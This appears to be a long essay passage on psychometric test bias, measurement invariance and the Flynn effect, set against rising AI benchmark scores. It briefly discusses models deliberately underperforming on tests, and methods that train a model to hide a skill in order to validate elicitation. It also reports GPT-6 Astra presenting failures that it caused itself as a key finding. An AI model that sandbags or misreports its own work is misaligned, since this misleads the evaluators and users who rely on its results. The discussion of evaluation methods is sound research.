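Training of this kind has practical limits. In the 2024 version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that making models' scores comparable takes a significant amount of fine-tuning, which not every tester can afford, and that suitable data may be expensive or may not exist. The data problem is probably worse for dangerous skills, since few people would want to assemble thousands of good examples of them. Testers can use harmless tasks that need similar steps, but then a low score may only mean that the practice was too different from the test.

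A model may also deliberately score below its ability. In that case, training that rewards good answers may reveal ability that no change of prompt would.

When a model still fails after training, the tester has to show that the training could have worked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for their own method by deliberately creating a lead and then removing it. A safety tester can similarly train a model that has the skill to hide it in its answers, then check whether the proposed practice brings it back. If the practice can't recover a known ability, failing to find one in a new model is little evidence that the ability is absent.

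## Statistical checks on whether scores mean the same thing in two groups

Teaching a class or fine-tuning a model takes time, and researchers often have only the answers that people or models have already given. Psychologists can still check those answers for bias, using statistical methods that are good at finding single questions that put one group at a disadvantage. These methods are much worse at finding a disadvantage across the whole test, the kind one would expect in people who have never taken that sort of test.

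### Equal ability, equal scores

The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993, and Sühr and colleagues want testers to apply it to AI models. Let X be the score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) the ability behind it, and g the group a test-taker belongs to. F stands for the distribution of scores, and the vertical bar means "given". The test is invariant if

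F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Once we know someone's ability, learning their group should not change the score we expect. The groups' average scores may still differ, as long as a difference in ability fully explains the gap.

Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers assume a simple relation between ability and the score on each question:

X = τ + λξ + ε.

The loading λ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability. The intercept τ is the expected score when ability is zero, and ε is noise. Researchers estimate these numbers separately in each group, then check how much the groups have in common. Each level in this table includes the ones above it:

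| Equal in both groups | Name of the level | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions go with which ability | Configural | Only the general structure of the test |
| Loadings (λ) | Metric | How strongly the ability goes with other things, such as school marks |
| Intercepts (τ) | Scalar, or strong | The groups' average ability |
| Variance of the noise (ε) | Strict | Raw scores, which are then equally precise in both groups |

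A Celsius thermometer and a Kelvin one have the same unit but different zeros, so they match only at the metric level. With one in each of two cities, someone who didn't know about the different zeros could compare how much the cities warmed up during the morning, but couldn't tell which was hotter. The same problem can occur with tests. Suppose λ is 1 and average ability is 5 in both groups, but τ is 2 in one group and 1 in the other. The average scores will be 7 and 6, and the whole gap will come from the test.

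Real tests often fail at the higher levels of invariance, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. The political scientist Christian Welzel and others think strict invariance is too much to ask of comparisons between countries, while Bart Meuleman and others reply that ignoring failures distorts the conclusions. Welzel has an interest in the answer, because a later analysis found that his widely used index of values is not invariant between countries.

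### One question in two groups

For questions that are simply right or wrong, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model with one number for each person and one for each question. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A person with ability 0.5 has a 62% chance of solving a question with difficulty 0. If the same question has difficulty 1 for another group, perhaps because of a bad translation, someone in that group with the same ability has a 38% chance. This difference of 24 percentage points between equally able people is called differential item functioning, or item bias.

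To find questions that work differently in two groups, researchers have to compare people of equal ability, which they can usually judge only from the rest of the test. They choose some anchor questions that they trust to work alike in both groups, use these to put everyone on one scale, and then check whether any other question is unexpectedly hard for one group. If two groups do equally well on nineteen questions and differ by 24 points on the twentieth, something is probably wrong with the twentieth. Somebody has to read the question to find out what, and may discover, for example, that the Swedish version translated "webbed feet" as "swimming feet", which hinted at the answer.

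### When every question is harder

Now suppose that a whole group is unfamiliar with the test genre, and that this adds the same amount, d, to the difficulty of every question. The chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, and

θ − (b + d) = (θ − d) − b.

The left side describes an able person facing a test that is unfairly hard for them, and the right side describes a less able person facing a fair test. Here are the chances of success on three questions when d is 1:

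| Difficulty of the question | Ability 0.5, familiar with the genre | Ability 0.5, unfamiliar | Ability −0.5, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 82% | 62% | 62% |
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 38% | 18% | 18% |

The last two columns are identical. A longer test or more test-takers would not help distinguish the two explanations, because both give the same probability to every possible set of answers. The factor model also cannot distinguish them when unfamiliarity lowers the score on each question in proportion to its loading.

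A bias that affects most of the questions can be even more misleading. If unfamiliarity makes eighteen of twenty questions harder for a group and does not affect the other two, a check that treats the majority as normal will flag the two fair questions as biased in the group's favour, and deleting them would make the test worse.

Some kinds of unfamiliarity do show up in the pattern of right and wrong answers. Under the formula score = u × c, a person who misunderstands a random half of the questions has half the usual chance of getting each one right. For someone with ability 0.5, the chances on the three questions in the table are 41%, 31% and 19%. A less able person who understood everything and had about the same total would have chances of 51%, 28% and 12%. So people who misunderstand questions at random fail more of the easy ones than others with a similar total. GPT-5's zero on the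 easy Solo puzzles is an extreme example. But the difference is usually modest, and careless test-takers and faulty marking can also produce it.

Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the test to distinguish a uniform bias from a difference in ability. The experiments on presentation and practice provide some, such as the reversal that Serpell found when children copied patterns in wire instead of drawing them. Test translators can also have bilingual people take both language versions, a design that Badham and colleagues describe. Because their ability stays the same, a general fall in their scores from one version to the other points to the translation, although bilingual people may differ from everyone else who takes the test.

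### Grades and jobs as outside evidence

In 1968 the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed judging whether a test is biased by checking its predictions. A college that uses a test to choose students relies on a line that predicts later grades from scores. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased against a group if its members consistently earn better grades than the line predicts.

Her definition can, in principle, catch a uniform bias. If unfamiliarity takes ten points off every score in a group, members who score 90 should later do as well as other people who score 100, and the line will underestimate their performance. Cleary compared Black and White students at three racially integrated colleges. At two of them, she found no significant difference between the groups' lines. At the third, the Black students earned lower grades than the common line predicted, so the test was, if anything,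 biased in their favor.

Arthur Jensen made this a central part of his case in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), a survey of the research. He concluded that the most widely used American tests of ability and achievement were largely unbiased against native-born, English-speaking minorities. The tests predicted about equally well for these groups, and internal checks showed few problems. Jensen limited the claim to groups that researchers had studied enough to judge, though for most nonverbal tests he extended it beyond English speakers. He also treated bias as a separate question from what had caused the gaps in scores. In 1982 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences largely agreed with him about prediction.

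The most important objection is that grades may share the test's faults. If timed written questions put one group at a disadvantage, they do so in college examinations too, and the same line predicting grades from scores will fit both groups despite that disadvantage. Jensen could answer that tests also predict success in job training and at work. That answer is stronger when success is measured by something like a sample of the work itself than by a supervisor's opinion.

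A second problem is that measurement error can let a biased test pass Cleary's check. Suppose, with invented figures, that ability averages 100 in group A and 90 in group B, and that noise makes up a fifth of the variance in scores within each group. The best estimate of someone's ability lies four-fifths of the way from their group's average to their score. If a member of each group scores 100, the estimate is 100 for the member of A but 98 for the member of B, whose above-average score probably includes some good luck. If later success depends only on ability, a common line will overestimate group B even though the test treats everyone alike. A biased test that lowered every group B score by 2.5 points would cancel this error and pass the check.

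Now suppose that B's real average is 92 and that unfamiliarity takes two points off every B score, so the scores still average 90. The estimate for a member of B who scores 100 becomes 92 + 0.8 × 10, which is 100. Both groups now fit the same line, so the biased test passes. Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that when groups differ in average ability, a test that measures both groups the same way will usually not predict the same way for both.

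This weakens Jensen's evidence but doesn't overturn it. In the example, measurement error can hide a two-point bias in a ten-point gap, but not an eight-point bias. If the measures of success were reasonably fair, his survey is good evidence that unfamiliarity with tests explained little of the gap between the American groups it covered.

Robert Thorndike raised a different objection in 1971, about fairness in selection. If two groups differ more on the test than in later performance, a cut-off score will admit a smaller share of the lower-scoring group than would have succeeded, even if the test passes Cleary's check.

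Jensen's conclusion doesn't carry over to Luria's villagers or to the unschooled children in Kunene. Nearly everyone in the American studies had spent years in schools that used such tests, so the studies had far less unfamiliarity with testing to detect. Good prediction also supports only a particular use of a test. If a test predicts how a Himba girl will cope with school, that doesn't show that it measures how well she controls her attention elsewhere.

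### Personality questionnaires given to models

In a 2025 position paper, Sühr and colleagues object to reading AI models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists choose and calibrate a test's questions on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the scores may mean nothing outside that population.

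Models have failed even the lowest level of invariance on personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Dorner and colleagues, which gave three language models a common Big Five personality questionnaire. People's answers fall into five groups of related items, but the models' answers did not, so their five scores did not describe five traits. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, an effect of up to 1.5 points.

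The largest study of this tendency is by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, and used another sample of 1,507 people for a set of tests about risk. A questionnaire on neuroticism contains forward items such as "I worry about things" and reversed items such as "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues' model of an answer x, with slightly different letters, is

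x = m + k(t − m) + s + ε.

Here m is the middle of the scale, t is the trait, k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones, and s is the response style, a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item is about. On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person with t = 4 and s = 0 gives a 4 to the item about worrying and a 2 to the item about keeping cool. Someone with t = 3 and s = 1 gives a 4 to both.

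Across many respondents, the covariance between the average forward answer and the average reversed answer equals the variance of s minus the variance of t. The correlation ρ is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait (t) and positive when they differ mainly in response style (s). Across the five traits, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The share of the variance between respondents that comes from response style is (1 + ρ)/2, which gives 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

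Five models answered every item with the same number, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation. Some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones, so the pattern was not simply a tendency to agree. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. Commercial models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 were less biased than open ones, but more biased than the average of the human sample.

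The percentages are shares of the differences between models, so they would also be high if the models hardly differed in personality. The models did cluster near the middle of every trait. Either way, such a questionnaire gives little support to the claim that one model is more neurotic than another.

Response style can also make a bad test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks. On those with few or no reversed items, the models' answers were consistent enough across items for Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of reliability with a maximum of 1, to reach 0.85 to 0.96. When half of the items were reversed, alpha fell to around zero or below. The choice of items therefore largely determined whether the models seemed to have stable traits.

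On a questionnaire without reversed items, a tendency to say yes causes a uniform shift, which internal checks miss. Reversed items expose the tendency because it pushes answers to them in the opposite direction from the trait. On multiple-choice tests of ability, testers can get a similar effect by varying the position of the right answer, so a model that favors the letter A gains nothing overall. But it is hard to see how to write a reversed item for unfamiliarity with tests, since few questions become easier when the test-taker doesn't know what the tester wants.

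*GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, has a form of the same problem. Twenty models chose between two defensible courses of action in each of 225 situations. Didenko and colleagues found that the models' ranking stayed much the same when the topic, role, language or randomness of the replies changed, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, and they take this as evidence that the benchmark is sound. However, a model that merely preferred second options would score high under every condition, because the order of the options was fixed and the option that counted towards a high score came second in 129 of the 141 situations where a simple word-based method could identify it. An early trial reportedly found no large effect of option order, but its details have not survived.

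Models' scores on different questionnaires may share more than response style. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores. It seemed to reflect partly how readily a model claims to have feelings and a body, and partly its tendency to give socially desirable answers. A model trained to deny having feelings could therefore look calm on one questionnaire and unsociable on another.

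None of these results shows that a model's mathematics score reflects response style. When a model solves a hard problem, it shows that it can solve that problem, whatever its other traits. Sühr and colleagues' argument is strongest against broad claims about personality or intelligence, and much weaker against the narrow claim that a model can do tasks like those in the test.

### The same questions in other languages

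For tests of ability, the Rasch model works on AI models much as it does on people. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applies it to about a hundred open models that answered the same questions in several languages. The study used the MGSM mathematics problems and a translated selection from MMLU, and estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language.

Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in the others, but the agreement varied. On the mathematics problems, the rank correlation of question difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian and 0.19 between French and Telugu. To look for item bias, the study used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors. Of the remaining MMLU questions, 31.8% had shifted significantly in difficulty relative to English, a smaller share than in mathematics.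 For Swahili, the MMLU share was 69%.

These shifts averaged 1.5 units on MMLU, enough to lower a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 18%, or raise it to 82%. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models. Questions on science and medicine were more stable than those on business, the humanities and social science, perhaps because their content depends less on where people live.

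The anchors remove any general difference in difficulty before the comparison starts, so this check won't show whether every question is harder in Swahili. With human groups, lower scores across the whole test could mean a harder test or weaker pupils. But the same model takes both versions, like the bilingual examinee in Badham and colleagues' design, and its knowledge of arithmetic does not change when the language does. Lower scores across the whole Swahili test therefore reflect the language, including the model's command of it.

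Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison of question formats worked the same way. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice answers could easily have concluded that the newer models led because they were better at science.

### Whether models form a population

These checks estimate statistics from a sample, which has to come from some population. Psychologists can define their population, for instance as adults living in a particular country, but it is much less clear what the population of AI models would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard that listed about 4,500 models. Developers had made many of these by further training a few original models.

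Anthropologists faced this difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor compared marriage customs among some 350 peoples. Francis Galton objected that some of them might have got their customs from a common source, so Tylor could not count them as separate cases. Language models share sources on a larger scale, because their developers train them on much of the same text, build on each other's published models, and sometimes train one model on another's output.

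A formula that Didenko and colleagues take from survey research gives an idea of the cost. If a sample consists of families with n members each, and r is the correlation between members of a family, one should divide the size of the sample by

1 + r(n − 1).

If the 4,500 models came from 45 originals, with 100 descendants each, and r were 0.9, the divisor would be about 90, and the models would give about as much information as 50 independent ones. These figures are invented, but they show why a list of thousands of models may be a small sample.

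It is also unclear what should count as one respondent. Meyer and colleagues counted each model in its default state as one, but some researchers instruct a single model to play many characters and treat it as a whole population. Models also change fast, so item difficulties estimated from one year's models may be wrong for the next year's, which have had different training.

Comparing one model with itself, under two prompts or in two languages, doesn't require a population. The problem arises when researchers claim that a test measures one thing in all models, as they do when they rank models by a single score. MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a developer who trains a model on legal questions can raise its average a good deal. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to call this a rise in general intelligence. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models,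 but think that measuring a trait requires more.

Rankings can also depend on the subject. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The differences are small, and the overall index is still a fair summary of two very strong models, but it is less helpful for choosing between them for software engineering.

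### Benchmark scores and real work

Cleary's method could be applied to AI by taking people and models with the same benchmark score and checking whether they later do equally good work. If the models do worse, the benchmark is biased in their favour as a predictor of work, even if every answer they gave was correct. This comparison doesn't require a theory of what a model's intelligence is.

There are good reasons to expect this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for these benchmarks, as schools coach pupils for the SAT, an American college admission test. Abilities that occur together in people also need not occur together in a model.

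Most of the evidence on real work so far comes from quality ratings, without a matched group of people for comparison. Fortune (2026) reports an MIT study in which models from late 2025 scored at least 7 ("minimally sufficient") on roughly 65% of work tasks. Their chance of reaching 9 ("superior") never exceeded 50%, however much time they had.

Epoch tested six newer models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026 the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. (This is a different measure from the 65% in the MIT study.) They did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of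 the work if a person had submitted it.

In November, Epoch repeated the comparison with the two models that had since taken the top places on its index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of these models nor the four others met the standard for employees.

This shows that a leading score on the index does not guarantee acceptable work, but the index may still predict which models will do better. The two models that did best on Epoch's tasks in October were also at or near the top of its index. Six models and one workplace are too few to fit Cleary's regression line with any confidence, and the index has no scores for Epoch's human staff.

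The relation between quality and usefulness may also be far from linear. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. If the chance rises to 95%, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but a modest improvement on each could still take a model's work on a task from useless to routine. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt.

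An employer's standards also include unstated rules, which a newcomer may break because of inexperience. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic, perhaps partly because it was unfamiliar with the house style, although it had seen many examples. Inexperience with unstated rules doesn't excuse GPT-6 Astra's mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

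## The Flynn effect and rising AI scores

For most of the twentieth century, each generation scored higher on intelligence tests than the one before it. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. The rise was much too fast for genetic change to explain. Either people had become better at thinking, or they had become better at tests in some narrower way. AI models' scores have risen even faster, and the same two explanations could apply.

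### Old tests, new tests and conscripts

The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large group, sets the group's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, and scores later test-takers against that group. A new edition gets a new group, whose average is also set at 100, so a rise in performance between editions doesn't show up in the average IQ.

Flynn found the rise by looking at studies in which the same people took an older and a newer edition of a test. In one example from *Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests* (Neisser, 1997), a group averaged 111.3 on the 1953 edition of a common adult test but only 103.8 on the 1978 edition. Because the same people took both, the difference must have come mainly from the comparison groups, with the adults of 1978 scoring about 7.5 points higher than those of 1953. In 1984 Flynn showed that people had scored higher on the older edition in nearly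 every such study. American gains were about three points a decade.

Two editions of a test contain different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare. Military records avoid this problem. The Netherlands, for example, gave its 18-year-old men the same 40 items from Raven's matrices year after year. With the 1952 average set at 100, the 1982 average was 121. Flynn's data for other countries, much of it published in 1987, also show rising scores.

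Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people and data from 1909 to 2013. The gains depended on the type of test:

| Type of test | Example of a task | IQ points gained per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning with little prior knowledge) | Continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Recognise a cube after someone has turned it | 3.0 |
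| Full-scale (a mixture) | A whole IQ test | 2.8 |
| Crystallised (knowledge) | Name a country's capital | 2.1 |

The rise was uneven. It ran at about seven points a decade between the world wars and about two during the second.

Psychologists were surprised that the largest gains came on puzzles such as Raven's, which many of them had thought depended very little on culture. People stayed at school longer as the century went on, so one would have expected vocabulary and general knowledge to improve most.

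Researchers also disagree about whether general ability rose. They agree about the scores but differ over which tests measure general ability best. Neisser treats Raven's as the best measure, and so finds the largest gains on the tests most closely tied to general ability. Pietschnig and Voracek consider knowledge tests the most closely tied to it, and conclude that the gains were not in general ability at all.

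### Taking the gains literally

Flynn thought that the gains were too large to be gains in intelligence. By convention, psychologists call people with an IQ above 130 "very superior" and treat an IQ below 70 as a sign of intellectual disability. Each category contains a little over 2% of the population. Neisser calculates that if a test means the same thing in every generation, American children of 1997 would average about 120 on a test from 1932, and a quarter of them would count as very superior. By 1997 standards, the children of 1932 would average about 80, and nearly a quarter would count as intellectually disabled.

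Pietschnig and Voracek's figures add up to a gain of about two standard deviations over the century from 1909. The average person in 1909 would therefore score about 70 today, and about half the population would fall below the cutoff for intellectual disability. Yet these people ran farms, shops and railways, and nobody at the time thought that half of them were unable to manage ordinary life.

Dutch IQ scores rose 21 points between 1952 and 1982. If this reflected an equal rise in intelligence, the Netherlands should have had far more brilliant people at the end of that period than at the start. Flynn said such countries should be enjoying "a cultural renaissance too great to be overlooked". He saw none, and concluded that the tests measured only a minor skill at solving abstract problems.

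The second half of the argument is weaker than the first, because it is hard to say what a renaissance would look like or who would notice it. Pietschnig and Voracek mention signs that other researchers have offered, such as younger top chess players and growing numbers of patents and scientific articles. None is very convincing, because chess players are better trained than they used to be, and there are more scientists, who have more reasons to publish. But the claim that nothing has changed also needs evidence.

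### Flynn's scientific spectacles

By 2007 Flynn had a more interesting explanation. A common children's IQ test asks how two things, such as dogs and rabbits, are alike. A child earns full marks for saying that both are mammals. Flynn thought a nineteenth-century American would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That answer is true and more useful to know, but it earns few marks. Scores on these questions had risen a lot, while scores for general knowledge, vocabulary and arithmetic had risen only modestly.

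Flynn said that people had put on "scientific spectacles", meaning that they had learned to sort the world into abstract categories and reason about hypothetical situations. Their great-grandparents could have been just as intelligent without these habits. In the formula score = u × s × g, the rise would be mostly in s, the learned skill that the test needs, with little change in g, the wider ability.

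Flynn took his examples of life without the spectacles from Luria. In one, reproduced on Language Log, a villager insisted that a chicken and a dog were not alike because one has two legs and the other four. He said no single word would cover both, but agreed that "animal" would when the interviewer suggested it. Another villager refused to call a fish or a crow an animal, and explained that a crow can eat a fish but a fish can't eat a crow.

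The first villager seems to have had the category but not thought to use it, which fits Flynn's account, although the villager may only have been agreeing with the visitor's suggestion. The second villager may have lacked the category, or may have used a word with a narrower meaning than "animal".

Luria's villagers are a poor guide to much of the rise because they had never been to school, while the Dutch conscripts of 1952 and most of the Americans who took the early IQ tests had. Luria's counts suggest that a year or two of lessons was enough to make young Uzbeks sort by category, so the conscripts should already have had the habit. Flynn must also show that people kept getting more used to abstraction long after everyone was at school, which requires evidence from people who went to school in different decades.

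The psychologist Richard Nisbett holds that East Asians prefer to group things by their relationships instead of by category. Mark Liberman of Language Log argues that if Nisbett and Flynn are both right, East Asians should do badly on IQ tests, but they don't seem to.

### Comparing equally able people from two generations

Measurement invariance requires equally able people to score alike, whether the groups compared are countries or generations. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) tested it across generations with five datasets. Three were new Dutch datasets, including adult IQ test results from 1967 and 1999, and two came from earlier studies. Invariance failed because the later generation scored higher than its estimated ability could explain, but only on some subtests.

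As a hypothetical example, suppose an IQ test has five subtests, and a rise in general ability would lift the score on each by about two points. Between 1967 and 1999, four of the scores rise by two points, and the fifth, on how things are alike, rises by eight. Someone from 1999 will then score six points higher on the fifth subtest than an equally able person from 1967. The total has risen by 16 points, but six of them come from something other than general ability.

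This kind of check usually can't detect a disadvantage that affects every question equally. Here the bias affected only some subtests, so the check could detect it. The result means that the whole gain can't be treated as a gain in the abilities the tests are meant to measure. It doesn't show how much of the gain was real or what else had changed.

Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*, proposed a specific account of what had changed on Raven's and illustrated it with symbol analogies, given here with letters. In the easy analogy "XB is to YE as XB is to Y_", the answer is E, which the solver can find by matching each letter with itself. In the harder analogy "XYB is to BXY as TXT is to YY_", matching letters doesn't help, because there is no T in the first half. The answer is X, because every letter appears exactly twice in each half.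 This rule is familiar, but the solver can't find it by looking at the letters individually. The solver has to ignore which letters appear and look for a role that different letters could fill.

Fox and Mitchum thought that later generations had become readier to do this. They sorted the 36 puzzles in the advanced version of Raven's by how much the matching parts differed in appearance and position, and by the number of rules in each puzzle. Then they compared how often two groups of young adults had solved each one. The first group was 2,256 people in Britain, tested around 1961, and the second was 1,611 students from four countries, born about fifty years after the first group.

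Puzzles were harder for both groups when they had less similar parts or more rules. But the later group's advantage was concentrated on the puzzles with dissimilar parts. Dissimilarity had a correlation of 0.60 with the advantage after controlling for the number of rules, while the number of rules had almost no correlation with the advantage (−0.10).

The groups had nearly the same average score, 60% and 63%, because the 1961 group was above average for its time, with air force recruits, applicants for engineering jobs and trainee teachers. The study shows that two generations reached about the same total in different ways, which is a failure of invariance, but it does not measure the rise itself. If general ability had also risen, a comparison of groups with nearly equal totals could hardly have detected it.

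A second study, by Fox and Mitchum, analyzed wrong answers on Raven's. Many wrong options satisfy some of a puzzle's rules, so a person's mistakes indicate how many rules they found. The study compared 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 with an average age of 19. Among people with the same total score, the older ones had found slightly more rules. They seem to have lost marks for another reason, possibly more trouble with dissimilar parts. A direct check on dissimilar parts found no such difference, which Fox and Mitchum attribute to the small number of suitable wrong options. This study also can't separate the effects of age and generation, a problem the first study doesn't have.

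This is better evidence for Flynn's idea than Luria's interviews, because it tests a prediction about which questions should have become easier, and that prediction mostly came true. The skill is still fairly narrow, since someone who looks for hidden roles in a pattern may be no better at running a farm.

### Guessing and practice

Another possible explanation is that people learned to guess. In the late 1980s Chris Brand suggested that people had become less cautious, and that timed multiple-choice tests reward this. Each puzzle in the advanced Raven's has eight options, so a person who guesses at random on twelve puzzles instead of leaving them blank will get 1.5 more right on average. The standard deviation among the students in Fox and Mitchum's second study was about five puzzles, so these guesses would add four or five IQ points.

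That is a useful gain, but much less than the 21 points in the Netherlands. Pietschnig and Voracek cite direct evidence that guessing contributed to the rise on both reasoning and knowledge tests, but that substantial gains remained after researchers controlled for it. Scores were also rising before most tests that invite guessing existed.

Armstrong and Woodley (2013) compare the Flynn effect to the gains people make when they retake a test. They sorted 14 tests by how far a test-taker can get by working out a few rules, and found that scores had risen more on the rule-based tests. The correlation was about 0.60, but with only 14 tests, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.86. Raven's fits the pattern, since it is unusually sensitive to both retesting and the Flynn effect.

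Neisser thought that practice could explain only a little of the rise in scores. Children who take the same test twice gain five or six points, and he took this as the most that familiarity with tests could add. But these children were already used to tests, so their gain is a poor guide to what a newcomer would gain. Familiarity has been the standard explanation since the Second World War, when American recruits outscored those of the First, but Neisser made the better point that scores kept rising for decades after tests had become common.

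### Food, lead and lessons

If better health caused the rise, people may really have become more intelligent. Adults in industrial countries have grown taller by more than a centimetre a decade, and Richard Lynn argued that their brains had grown too. Poor nutrition surely holds some children back, but Fox and Mitchum note that food supplements raise scores only slightly, and that nutrition did not improve in the same places and periods as scores. Removing lead from petrol and paint may have added four or five points in the United States since the 1970s, according to Pietschnig and Voracek. It can't explain the earlier gains, because exposure to lead was increasing then.

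An extra year of school raises IQ by between one and five points, depending on the method of study, so more schooling is an obvious possible cause of the Flynn effect. Neisser describes a study of about 10,000 children in Jerusalem in which a year of school improved scores even on items from Raven's, though less than on tests of words and numbers. Two findings nevertheless count against extra years of school as the main cause. Dutch conscripts with the same level of education gained almost as much as conscripts in general, and American primary-school children gained about as much as adults, although nearly all children of that age were already at school in the 1930s. These findings are much weaker evidence against a change in what schools teach, such as more time on pictures, diagrams and puzzles.

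Pietschnig and Voracek conclude that education helped raise scores but can't explain the large gains in reasoning. No single cause explains the whole pattern, and several probably contributed at different times.

### The recent declines

Scores have since stopped rising in many places. According to Pietschnig and Voracek, after 1985 gains on reasoning tests slowed to about two points per decade, and gains on knowledge tests almost ended. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries.

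In 2018 the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested explanations for the fall such as immigration and people with lower scores having more children. They compared the scores of brothers, who share parents and a home, among Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. The rise, turning point and decline all appeared within families, and were as large as among conscripts overall. A change in which families have children can't make a younger brother score lower than an older one, so the cause must be an environmental change between their childhoods.

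Norwegians' scores may have fallen without their thinking getting worse. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that the sharp falls were in arithmetic and vocabulary. Storsve and colleagues attribute the fall in arithmetic to young people's reliance on digital tools for calculation, and the fall in vocabulary to outdated words in the test. A newer analysis, which checked the Norwegian tests for invariance, also suggests that the trend may owe more to changes in how the tests work and to people specialising in particular skills than to changes in thinking ability. If so, we should be as suspicious of the declines as of the gains.

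The newest results are mixed. In representative samples from German-speaking countries, Raven's scores did not change between 2001 and 2011, then rose again through 2024, sometimes by as much as 11 points a decade. Scores on other tests in the same countries have both risen and fallen.

### What a rise in AI scores shows

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

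Scores on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index have risen too. Epoch places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale by using models tested on several of them as links, much as Flynn used people who had taken two editions of a test. Epoch calculated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Epoch reported in its newsletter a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

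Guessing can't explain the result on Tier 4, because the problems have definite answers that a guesser would almost never get right. Practice is a more serious alternative explanation. Developers train models on large numbers of mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 problems are of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead of 19 percentage points over older ones on school mathematics disappeared once the older models had the same practice. The index can't correct for this, because it also rises if practice raises newer models' scores on most of its benchmarks.

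The size of the rise in AI scores does not rule out practice as the cause. In the Rasch model, which relates ability and difficulty to the chance of a right answer, going from 5% to 97.6% on a typical problem takes a change of about 6.6 units. Going from 40% to 60%, roughly the effect of practice in that experiment, takes 0.8. But a developer can give a model far more practice than that experiment did, so its result does not limit how much practice can raise scores. Neisser's argument about retesting, which also relied on size, has the same flaw.

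Researchers who have kept an old AI model's parameters can give it extra practice and test it again, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Flynn could not give the conscripts of 1952 extra practice and retest them as they were then. AI researchers could also copy Fox and Mitchum's design by taking an old and a new model with the same total score and checking whether they solve the same problems.

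### Proofs that no benchmark contained

Better evidence comes from work that was not set as a test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

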